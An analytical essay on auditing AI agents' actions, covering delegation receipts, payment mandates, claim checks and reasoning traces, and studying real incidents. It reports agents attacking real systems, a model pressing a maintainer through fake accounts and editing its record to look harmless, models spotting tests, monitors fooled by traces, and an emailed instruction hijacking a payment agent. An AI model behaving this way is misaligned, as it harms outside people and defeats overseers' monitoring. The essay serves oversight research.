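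The draft contradicts itself on the basic question of whether a receipt can be reused. One passage rejects a receipt only if two checks use it at the same time, but the pseudocode rejects any receipt that has already appeared in the session. Taken literally, the pseudocode would allow only one action per session, which defeats the purpose of signing in advance. A compromised agent could also ignore the checks, since its own software runs them. Nelson proposes enforcing them in hardware and the operating system's kernel, but the prototype so far only simulates the hardware part.

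### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Nelson turns the rule that authority can only shrink along a chain into three conditions. If *A* is the set of allowed actions, *D* the set of forbidden actions and *T* the time window, one agent (the parent) can pass authority to another (the child) only if:

- *A*(child) ⊂ *A*(parent)
- *D*(child) ⊇ *D*(parent)
- *T*(child) ⊆ *T*(parent)

Suppose a user allows the payables agent to pay suppliers 2207 and 3310 from Monday to Friday but forbids it to change bank details. The agent can let a second agent pay supplier 2207 until Wednesday. It cannot let the second agent pay supplier 4415, work on Saturday or change bank details. The user must sign the first receipt in the chain, because otherwise an agent could claim authority the user never gave it. The recommended limit is three hand-overs of authority.

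The child's set of actions must be strictly smaller than the parent's, so an agent with only one permission cannot pass it on unless the user grants the agent another. Allowing the sets to be equal would avoid this problem without letting authority grow.

*Agent Passport System* (2026) also prevents spending limits from increasing along a delegation chain. Some component must still keep a running total, because an agent with a $50,000 budget could give two others $30,000 each.

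Cancelling authority is also harder. In Nelson's draft, revoking one agent's receipt leaves the receipts below it valid unless the person revoking it cancels them too. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each hand-over, so the final service does not have to rely solely on whoever issued the latest token.

### When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to shopping through mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy or pay. Early accounts, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates, but the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has replaced these with checkout and payment mandates. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

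If the user is present, they see the final basket on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model, and they sign for that purchase. If they are absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits on what the agent can do. In an account by Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, these limits include a budget and the permitted payment methods. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for one basket, and the merchant and the payment provider check the closed mandates against those limits.

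In August 2026 Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, described a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The article appeared in Fortune as *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) and in Stuff as *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026). Fortune's headline described AP2 as no help with unapproved purchases, but the criticism in the article is narrower. Luitel objects that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone retrieves it later. The specification does put dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope.

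The value of the records depends on what went wrong, so the headline goes too far. If the user set a 30-dollar limit and the agent paid 45 dollars, the mandates support the buyer, since the merchant should have refused the sale. If the agent paid 25 dollars for the wrong size and the mandate specified no size, the same records support the merchant. In Luitel's example, the user never authorised a purchase, so a merchant following AP2 should have no valid mandate and must refuse. The purchase goes through because an older access token still permits checkout.

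The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers it a threshold question in a dispute whether the agent acted within its authority. AP2 provides good evidence on that, but weaker evidence on whether the mandate matched the user's request. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, and the specification does not cover how the agent turns a request into limits. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the original request so that investigators can compare it with the mandate.

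AP2 also relies on the shopping agent not to use one open mandate for several purchases, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A merchant cannot tell from its own records whether the agent has already used the mandate elsewhere. EMILIA has the system that carries out the payment check whether a mandate has already been used, which is safer.

### Approval fatigue and batches

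People who have to approve every action may stop reading what they approve. Schrock calls this the usual failure of human approval at high volume, although the draft cites no data. Nelson warns that a malicious company could send requests in quick succession to wear the user down, and recommends a minimum interval between requests.

Schrock would reserve signatures for rare, high-risk actions and monitor how quickly approvers sign and how often they refuse. The receipts already contain the signing times. In the wire example, the service issued the request at 17:21:05 and the approver signed at 17:24:40, just over three and a half minutes later. Signing a $2.4 million transfer in two seconds would suggest the approver did not read it. A slow signature is weaker evidence that the approver read the request carefully, because they may not have looked at the phone right away.

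Batching approvals reduces the number of requests. Zhao describes a policy under which one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person approves them all at once. An accounts department could similarly show the controller a list of 40 invoices, with their payees, amounts and total, and have the controller sign the whole list. Adding a 41st payment or changing an amount would then invalidate the approval. A delegation to pay any verified supplier up to 50,000 dollars lacks this protection because the controller never sees the individual payments. But a wrong payment may be easier to miss in a list of 40 than on its own. None of these proposals includes data on which method catches more errors, so the choice must depend on how much harm a missed error could do.

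*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing that divides actions by risk. By default, its agents can read freely and change files within the user's project, but the user must confirm riskier changes. The user must also confirm every workflow submission, even after turning off confirmation for routine commands. A payments system could similarly use a delegation for looking up invoices, batch approval for payments to regular suppliers, and individual signatures for new beneficiaries or unusually large amounts. Its receipts should state which kind of approval the controller gave, because "approved by controller" could mean that the controller saw the payment or only a limit that covered it.

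## The case for leaving the agent's reasoning out

The payments gateway correctly allowed the transfer of 48,000 dollars under version 7 of the policy, whether the agent had read an invoice accurately, mistaken a reminder for a new invoice or obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. A reviewer can confirm this without knowing which of these happened.

To stop duplicate payments, the company needs a rule against paying an invoice twice and a list of paid invoices to check against. A second payment would break that rule even if the agent believed the invoice was new, and a muddled reasoning trace would not make a proper payment a violation.

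### Reasons do not confer authority

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) defines an authorisation decision as a function of the proposed action, the policy and the state of the system. In one example, the authorising component holds an email for approval under version 12 of a policy. Running the same inputs again gives the same result, but a stricter policy or a changed state leads to a refusal. Fatmi deliberately excludes any judgement about whether the agent's intent was correct, because decisions that depended on it would not be reproducible.

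"State" has to include earlier steps in the session, as the refused email showed and as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally. It also has to include any totals that several agents share. Both the steps and the totals are facts about what the agents did, not what they were thinking.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) separate information that may guide a decision from information that can authorise one. Suppose a user lets an agent send a summary to the contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, but a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent could truthfully explain that it added Bob because of that instruction, but Bob would still not be an authorised recipient.

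Security is another argument for leaving the reasoning out. If an agent could get permission by giving a good reason, an attacker who controlled the agent would only have to write one, and a refused agent could keep rewording its request until it was approved.

None of this requires leaving the trace out of the record, since a record can hold material that played no part in the decision. Mindburn, which proposes its own receipt model, argues for leaving it out because a receipt should hold what someone needs to verify the decision, and private chain-of-thought would add privacy and retention problems without helping with verification. Mindburn concedes that such a receipt doesn't prove the model reasoned correctly, and that a poor policy can produce valid receipts for bad actions. It claims only that a reviewer can tell whether the action was authorised. The argument assumes that the authorising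 component is not itself a model that read the trace.

### Replacing prose with claims a server can check

Prose is also hard for software to check. If an agent writes that it is "paying a regular supplier's routine invoice", the software has no obvious way to compare "regular" or "routine" with the company's records. It can easily compare "supplier 2207, 48,000 dollars" with the agent's call and the supplier register.

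In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) build a system on this difference. Before a tool runs, the agent must submit a structured explanation of the proposed action. The server treats every entry as an untrusted claim and compares it with facts it holds independently. One source of these facts is an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user's current request permits.

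| What the agent claims | What the server compares it with | Result of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Intent certificate | Deny |
| Tool | Trusted tool registry and the tools available for this request | Deny |
| Operation, target and destination | The actual call and the certificate | Deny |
| Maximum amount or number of records | The actual call and the certificate | Deny if wrong, review if missing |
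| Policy rules that apply | Current policy | Deny if invented, review if missing |
| Risk level | The server's own rating | Review if understated |
| Untrusted material the agent read | The server's record of the agent's context | Deny if omitted |
| Digests of the certificate, policy and call | Current versions | Deny if out of date, review if missing |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Review if high |

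The check has three outcomes. It returns "allow" only if every claim matches and the tool is not high-risk. It returns "review" for uncertainty, incomplete evidence, high-risk tools, or facts the server needs but cannot obtain. It returns "deny" if a claim or the call itself contradicts a fact that matters for execution, or if the current policy forbids the action. A review can produce a draft but cannot run anything. If a person approves the draft, the server must fetch the current facts and decide again.

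The explanation can tighten a decision but never widen it. Zhu and Wang rank the outcomes allow < review < deny and take the most restrictive of three separate decisions:

final decision = max(ordinary authorisation, claim check, controls on effects)

A maximum is never lower than any of its parts, so even a perfect explanation cannot get an action approved if the ordinary rules refuse it. Similarly, an action goes to review if the agent reports high uncertainty, but reporting low uncertainty does not help the agent because the server cannot verify it. The agent may add a short summary for human readers, which does not affect the decision.

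### The containment rule in numbers

For amounts, the claim check applies this rule:

actual amount ≤ declared amount ≤ permitted amount

The call gives the actual amount, the agent's explanation gives the declared amount, and the intent certificate gives the permitted amount, for example up to 50,000 dollars.

| Actual | Declared maximum | Permitted | Result of the amount check |
|---|---|---|---|
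| 48,000 | 48,500 | 50,000 | match |
| 48,000 | 4,800 | 50,000 | deny |
| 48,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 | deny |
| 52,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 | deny |
| 48,000 | missing | 50,000 | review |

In the row with a declared maximum of 4,800 dollars, the payment of 48,000 is within the permitted amount, so a server that compared only those two figures would allow it. Comparing the payment with the agent's claim reveals a mismatch, which suggests that the agent meant to pay 4,800 and added a zero, or that something changed the call. In the row where all the agent's figures are 52,000, the agent described its action honestly, but the payment is still not permitted.

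Checking the agent's claim against its call doesn't catch a mistake that appears in both. If the agent misread an invoice for 4,800 dollars as 48,000, it would probably write 48,000 in both the claim and the call, and the check would pass. Zhu and Wang accept that the same model may produce both the call and the explanation, so they never treat agreement between the two as enough. Even if the amounts matched, the payment would probably go to a person, because their banking examples treat payments as high-risk.

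### How the claim check performed

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, with 17 versions of each of eight tasks, such as exporting records or creating an expense. One version of each task was correct. Of the other 128 scenarios, 96 contained a hard contradiction, such as the wrong tool or an excessive amount, and 32 had a softer problem, such as missing policy evidence. The full check denied all 96 hard cases and sent all 32 soft ones to review. It allowed five of the eight correct cases and sent the other three to review, as its rules require.

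Weaker versions of the check allowed many of the 96 hard cases. One that accepted any non-empty written justification allowed 60, and one that required the right fields but did not check their values allowed 55. A version that compared the claims with the call, but not with the user's request or the current policy, allowed 35. These results support checking claims against independent facts. They are weaker evidence against written justifications, because the version that accepted them checked only that the text wasn't empty. A person or another model reading the same text might have caught some of the contradictions.

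The same authors wrote the scenarios, the expected answers and the checker, so the perfect score shows the software follows its own rules. It does not measure how often the check would stop real attacks or block legitimate work in deployment. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether reviewers understand the records. Both authors are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains OpenPort, the software the check plugs into. They have not released the code or the detailed results.

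A separate test connected the checker to OpenPort, which could only create drafts. The full check forwarded none of the 48 hard cases and let all 20 soft or correct ones become drafts. Because nothing ran, the test did not cover the server's recheck of drafts after approval.

Real models were less reliable at writing the claims. In July 2026 Zhu and Wang gave four hosted models 12 synthetic tasks, twice each, and compared the checker's decisions with the expected ones. The decisions matched in 71 of 96 first attempts. After feedback from the checker, the figure fell to 66, because eight attempts got worse and three improved. When the models had to repair a deliberately faulty explanation, 19 of 32 attempts gave the expected result. When a later version of the checker was applied to the saved claims, the three figures fell to 70, 65 and 17.

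The results varied widely by model. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B matched on all 24 of their first attempts, while Nemotron 3 Nano 30B matched on seven and often produced claims that the software could not parse. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched on all 16 attempts that received a response, but the hosting service failed on the other eight. The prompts included the server's facts, which made the task easier than it might be in practice.

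These failures are mostly a risk to usefulness rather than safety. The checker allowed none of the 64 attempts that should have been denied, but if a model writes bad claims, legitimate work will be refused or sent to reviewers.

Zhu and Wang also adapted 12 attacks from the banking part of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The existing rule for high-risk tools already sent all 12 to review, and the full check denied them instead. That saves reviewers some work and gives them a clearer reason, but none of the 12 would have run immediately without the full check.

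### When the policy depends on purpose

The main objection is that some policies depend on why someone acts. A hospital may let staff open a patient's record only to treat that patient. Two doctors could make identical requests for the same record, one to prepare for an appointment and the other out of curiosity.

In one US case, the same act broke one rule but not another. *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, from the UNC School of Government, describes a Georgia police sergeant, Van Buren, who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He had valid access, but his department allowed searches only for law enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the relevant part of the federal computer-fraud statute does not cover people who have improper motives for obtaining information otherwise available to them. A record of his access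 rights and the search would therefore be enough to decide whether he broke the statute, but not whether he broke the department's policy, which depended on why he searched.

Defenders of structured records can reply that the agent should declare a purpose and the authorising component should check it against outside facts. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) splits this check into whether the user may perform the action on that data for that purpose and whether the purpose can be achieved.

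*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to a customer-service agent. The policy ties each tool to a purpose and each purpose to the data it needs. To handle a refund, the agent may look up an email address and an order number. If a message leads the agent to collect a date of birth, the monitor can flag the extra data without reading the agent's reasoning. It can also flag the use of customer data for analytics if the policy does not declare that purpose.

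For medical records, the outside facts might be appointments, prescriptions and test orders. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tested how many record accesses such facts could explain, using a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Simple rules, such as "the patient had an appointment with this doctor" or "this user had opened the record before", explained 90% of the accesses.

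Most of that came from users reopening the same record. The rules based on appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of accesses in which a user opened a record for the first time. One reason is that an appointment names the doctor but not the nurses working with the doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the logs to identify groups of staff who tended to open the same records, and added these groups to the rules. The improved rules explained over 94% of all accesses on the final day.

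An access can be explained and still be improper. Under the repeat-visit rule, a curious employee's first look at a record would explain the second. The groups could also explain a nurse's access to the record of a neighbour whom a colleague is treating. Fabbri and LeFevre tested for false explanations using random pairs of users and patients, which are much easier to detect than snooping by someone who works nearby. The method is better suited to choosing which accesses to investigate, although at the same rate a full week could still leave up to 270,000 unexplained.

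### What a log can and cannot show about purpose

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) explains why better data would not fully solve the problem. It defines an action as being for a purpose if the action is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can then work out which actions someone pursuing only the permitted purpose might take, and compare them with the log.

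Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice the physician owns. In the auditor's model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. If the log shows that the X-ray was enough and the physician still sent it, the auditor can conclude that the referral was not for treatment, because it only delayed the diagnosis. If the X-ray was not enough, the referral is consistent with treatment, but equally consistent with wanting the fee. An auditor can therefore use the log to disprove a claimed purpose, but they consider it practically impossible to prove one this way.

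The inference is reversed when a rule bans a purpose, such as profit. If nobody seeking a profit would have taken the logged actions, the auditor can conclude that the physician obeyed the rule. If the actions fit a profit motive, the auditor cannot tell whether the physician obeyed it.

People can also fake the outside facts. In January 2026 Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, a health information exchange, and some of its clients. According to Healthcare Dive, the suit alleges that clients obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to need them for treatment, then used them for financial gain. Health Gorilla and one of the clients, LlamaLab, deny wrongdoing. As part of their evidence, the plaintiffs say that another client shared far fewer records than it retrieved, and that those it shared showed no sign of treatment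 by a clinician.

The plaintiffs also allege that the companies used sham provider numbers and added junk data to patients' records to fake treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*. If so, checking the declared purpose against those records could have made a false purpose look true. Even the requester's identity can be in doubt. Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, reported that in June Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving over 100,000 records, and that the company said it did not know who had taken them.

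### Which policies remain out of reach

A declared purpose is enough if the organisation is willing to replace it with conditions it can check. "Only for treatment" might become "only for staff with an appointment, referral or test order for this patient in the last 30 days". A receipt can hold all the evidence for that rule. Someone with an appointment and a bad motive would still pass. Tschantz and colleagues accept this because that person is "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons".

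That answer is reasonable if the motive makes no difference to what happens. A patient who needed the referral receives the same test whether or not the physician wanted the fee. The answer is much less convincing when the harm comes from later use of the information, as when a doctor opens a record before an appointment and then sells the contents. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes certificates that narrow an agent's tools to the user's current request, acknowledges that they do not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose. Neither a receipt for the original access nor a reasoning trace written at the time can prove this either, so a reviewer would need records of the later use.

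A rule against using more data than necessary is hard to check from a receipt for another reason. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second agent may need every permission it uses to carry out its plan, even though the local plan would have done the job and disclosed less. The receipt would show that the upload was permitted but not that it was necessary. A reviewer could still work out the alternatives from the task and the available tools, without the agent's account of how it chose.

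The remaining policies forbid a motive even when the action and its consequences would be the same without it. Structured fields cannot show whether an agent has broken such a policy. A reasoning trace might, if the agent wrote that it was opening records to find people for a lawsuit. A trace that gives treatment as the reason would add little, because it is another declaration by the agent, and only experiments can show how far to trust it.

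## The case for recording the reasoning as well

Suppose the 48,000-dollar payment to supplier 2207 turns out to be a duplicate of one made in August. Version 7 of the policy had no rule against paying an invoice twice, so the gateway was right to allow the payment, and the receipt shows this. But someone in accounts now has to prevent a repeat, and the receipt would look the same whichever of these three reasoning traces the agent had left.

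| What the agent wrote | What went wrong | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier has sent a new invoice for 48,000 dollars." | It mistook a reminder for an invoice | Show the agent which invoices the company has already paid |
| "The email tells payment agents to settle this balance today." | It obeyed an instruction from outside the company | Stop outside text from directing the agent, and check what else it did after reading the email |
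| "The register shows this invoice as paid, but paying it will close the task." | It noticed the problem and carried on | Take the model off payments and look for the same behaviour in its other work |

A rule against paying an invoice twice would have blocked all three payments. But whoever wrote the email could next ask for something the policy still allows, and an agent that knowingly ignores a problem in one task may do the same in tasks that have no gateway.

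People who want to record the reasoning can accept that it doesn't decide whether the payment was authorised. They argue that an authorised action can still be mistaken, manipulated or badly motivated, and that it is hard to write a good rule against a failure nobody understands. A trace can also include things that a receipt leaves out because the agent never proposed them as actions, such as a plan it rejected or the document that made it change course.

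### A format with a place for reasoning

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a signed record of an agent's whole session. The February version was due to expire on 29 August 2026. Each entry has a type: a user's message, the model's reply, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning or a system event. Entries have identifiers and can point to a parent entry, so a reviewer can trace a payment back through the steps that led to it.

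The draft's premise is that people and organisations remain responsible for what their agents do, and therefore need to be able to understand an agent's decisions afterwards. This becomes harder when one machine's action triggers another's. Birkholz and colleagues also cite the payment card industry's standards council, which recommends that logs should, where possible, be sufficient to audit both the inputs and the reasoning process behind an AI system's output.

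One of the draft's seven goals is to help reviewers detect unusual behaviour, including inconsistencies between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Zhu and Wang's claim check catches such conflicts only in the fields an agent must fill in, such as the amount. A reasoning entry can also reveal conflicts outside those fields. For example, the agent might write that it will ask the clerk before paying, then pay without asking.

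The format provides the entries, but a person or another program has to compare them. As with the claim check, agreement between them proves little. The draft also includes reasoning only "where available", and some model providers return only a summary of the trace or nothing.

The record must also match what happened in the session, which is the draft's first goal. A signature alone cannot establish this, so Birkholz and colleagues want the record to come with evidence of how the recording software produced it. This evidence would come from an existing IETF method for checking the state of a remote machine.

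*vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) puts this kind of record in the same file as the agent's conversation with the people it worked with. A reviewer could then compare the clerk's request with how the agent interpreted it, which AP2's mandates don't support on their own. The draft, which was due to expire on 21 November 2026, also lets companies remove or encrypt individual reasoning entries.

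### What the action records settled in a real incident

Two investigations published in October 2026 show what reasoning traces contribute in practice. They examined an incident that July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

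According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

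AISI discovered the incident through its general security monitoring, not by reading the agent's reasoning. On 28 July, the monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then looked at the agent's activity, found the code submission, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they reviewed every run with automated transcript scans and expert analysis.

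The action records were enough to establish what the agents had done. To decide whether an action was outside the exercise, investigators also needed to know who the target was. The maintainer had no connection to AISI's test, so targeting them was outside the exercise regardless of what the agent thought.

A complete record of actions still mattered, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the code. An investigator who saw only the edited version on GitHub could have been misled, but a full list of the agent's calls would include the edits.

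In August, AISI could not establish why the agent had done it. The report lists several contributing factors, but AISI was not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the situation was a fictional test.

### What the reasoning traces added

AISI's later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), had full access to the models' reasoning. It found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. The model commonly inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use coding assistants have such files too, so the file was no evidence either way.

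The traces could be inconsistent even within a single argument. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real but apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted how often models used them when asked directly whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. All the invalid justifications supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. In a preliminary look at Mythos 5's reasoning traces, the researchers found similar patterns. They concluded that the model was probably engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete the task, or something that works like one,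 biases how the model reads the evidence.

The traces also helped explain why models did not attack. AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios similar to the original incident. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main reason in its trace when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
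|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their traces suggest different risks. A model that stops because it cannot create an account may go further when it can. This difference is probably the best evidence in either investigation for recording reasoning, although the classification of reasons is only indicative because many traces mixed the two kinds. The models' actions also revealed part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks before stopping and Opus 5.5 never did.

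The traces also gave investigators a reason to doubt some of the good results. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising a test.

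The two organisations differ on this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may be a reason for the drop in attacks. With only the action records, the drop would have looked like straightforward progress.

Many traces left out the most important issue, harm to real people or systems. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the original attack included explicit reasoning about it. In the rest, a reviewer could not tell from the trace whether the model had taken harm into account.

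### Why the investigators also reran the models

A trace records what a model wrote, but it can't show whether the model would have acted differently if it had written something else. To test that, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The investigators edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet.

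Misleading evidence does not appear to be the only reason Mythos 5 attacked, since better evidence did not reduce the attacks. Even with 16 edits, the model continued the attack in every observed run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

They also asked the model direct questions at the same point. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Because the model's answers about the attack did not predict what it would do, an interview after the event is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

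Rerunning the situation with other models helps show how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The test conditions allowed the attack, but most of the difference came from the model.

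Anthropic had already learned not to rely on traces alone. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. All the prompts had stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. The models had often written that the targets were simulated, so Anthropic initially said that they appeared to have attacked because they believed this. In September it withdrew that explanation, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. By then it had read the traces more thoroughly, rerun the models with altered evidence and examined their internal activity.

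| Model | What it did | What it wrote | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and accessed a company's database | The environment was a simulation | Clearer evidence made little difference until it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | The internet was a replica, until it realised otherwise | It usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck |
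| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | The company was real but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that it lacked authorisation |

A record of actions alone would show three attacks on outside systems, but the investigations suggest they need different remedies. Clearer statements of what is authorised would probably help with Opus 4.7, but would be much less dependable with Mythos 5. The internal model's trace makes it look like the most trustworthy of the three, because it stopped as soon as it wrote that the target was real, but the reruns make that much less reassuring.

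Another test also suggests that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident without the surrounding history. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The model's internal activity provided weak evidence of the same bias, and some of its statements may have been more confident than its internal state.

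Traces can also mislead the people and software that review them. Anthropic found in testing that a new set of monitors, which read models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though they caught the others. In that incident, the model had reasoned that everything was simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Reviewers would be wise to establish what the agent did, and whether it was allowed, before they read its explanation.

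Investigators still need the traces. Järviniemi and colleagues call their analysis of the reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident at all, though they say it is unclear how to verify it. Investigators drew explanations to test from the traces, and controlled experiments can help show how far to trust such explanations in general.

Reruns also require more than a stored trace. Investigators need the prompts, the tool results, any summaries the harness wrote and access to the same version of the model. If the harness feeds earlier reasoning back to the model, they need that too, because it is part of the model's input. A decision receipt includes almost none of this. For the duplicate payment, the company would have to keep the full session to find out whether the agent would have paid without the email.

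Even then, someone has to find the right session. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from sessions that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, Anthropic found those transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Receipts could make such searches easier by giving investigators a short, structured list of actions to start from.

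### Whether it was permitted and why it happened

Some of AISI's runs show how separate these two questions can be. The instructions for those runs mistakenly prohibited the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions. The instruction and the attempted attack are enough to show a violation, whatever the model's reasoning was.

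Investigators can also find part of the cause without the reasoning. The instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking them. Open internet access and the lack of live monitoring also contributed to the wider incident, and AISI could identify both from its own set-up. Records of configurations and prompts may therefore explain a good deal before anyone reads the reasoning. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where the instructions were correct, and the investigators needed the reasoning and the reruns to learn more about those cases.

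The separation is less clear when nobody has written the rule down. In the incidents that Anthropic examined, none of the prompts specified which systems the agent could attack. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was in scope because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. A reviewer had no written policy to check that assumption against. The trace helps here by revealing the gap, but the remedy is a better rule. An authorising component with a list of permitted targets would have refused the attack whatever Opus 4.7 had assumed.

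Different organisations may also have to answer the two questions. Kumari reports that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had accessed some of its internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI said that its models were involved, during internal testing. An organisation in Hugging Face's position can use its own records to show that someone accessed its systems without permission, but it has no record of the agent's instructions or reasoning, which exist only where the agent ran.

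Anyone outside the company that runs an agent therefore depends on that company to learn why the agent acted. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts of the GitHub incident, while a larger group could see redacted versions. They also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. A customer disputing a 48,000-dollar payment would rarely have the influence to arrange anything similar.

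## Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

A customer who obtained the full reasoning trace behind a disputed payment would still have to decide how much of it to believe. A trace is faithful if its steps match the reasoning that produced the action, which is roughly how *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the term. A trace is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect what the agent does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats the two properties as separate, and a trace can have either without the other.

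Suppose an instruction in an email caused the duplicate payment of 48,000 dollars. Here are two traces the agent might have left:

- "The register shows this invoice as paid, but paying it will close the task." This leaves out the email, so it is unfaithful. But anyone reading it in time could stop the payment, so it is monitorable.
- "eml instr > 2207 settle > go." This includes the real cause, so it is faithful. A reader who doesn't know the shorthand could not tell what the agent was about to do, so it is not monitorable.

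Shorthand can make written reasoning harder to interpret. The UK's AISI found that GPT-6 Astra writes in a compressed style, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. AISI could generally follow the reasoning, but more phrases had unclear meanings than in earlier models.

Software that blocks bad payments can use an unfaithful trace as long as it is monitorable, but a reviewer who has to explain a payment afterwards needs a faithful one.

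### Planting a cause and looking for it in the trace

Nobody can look up what caused a model's answer, so researchers supply a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
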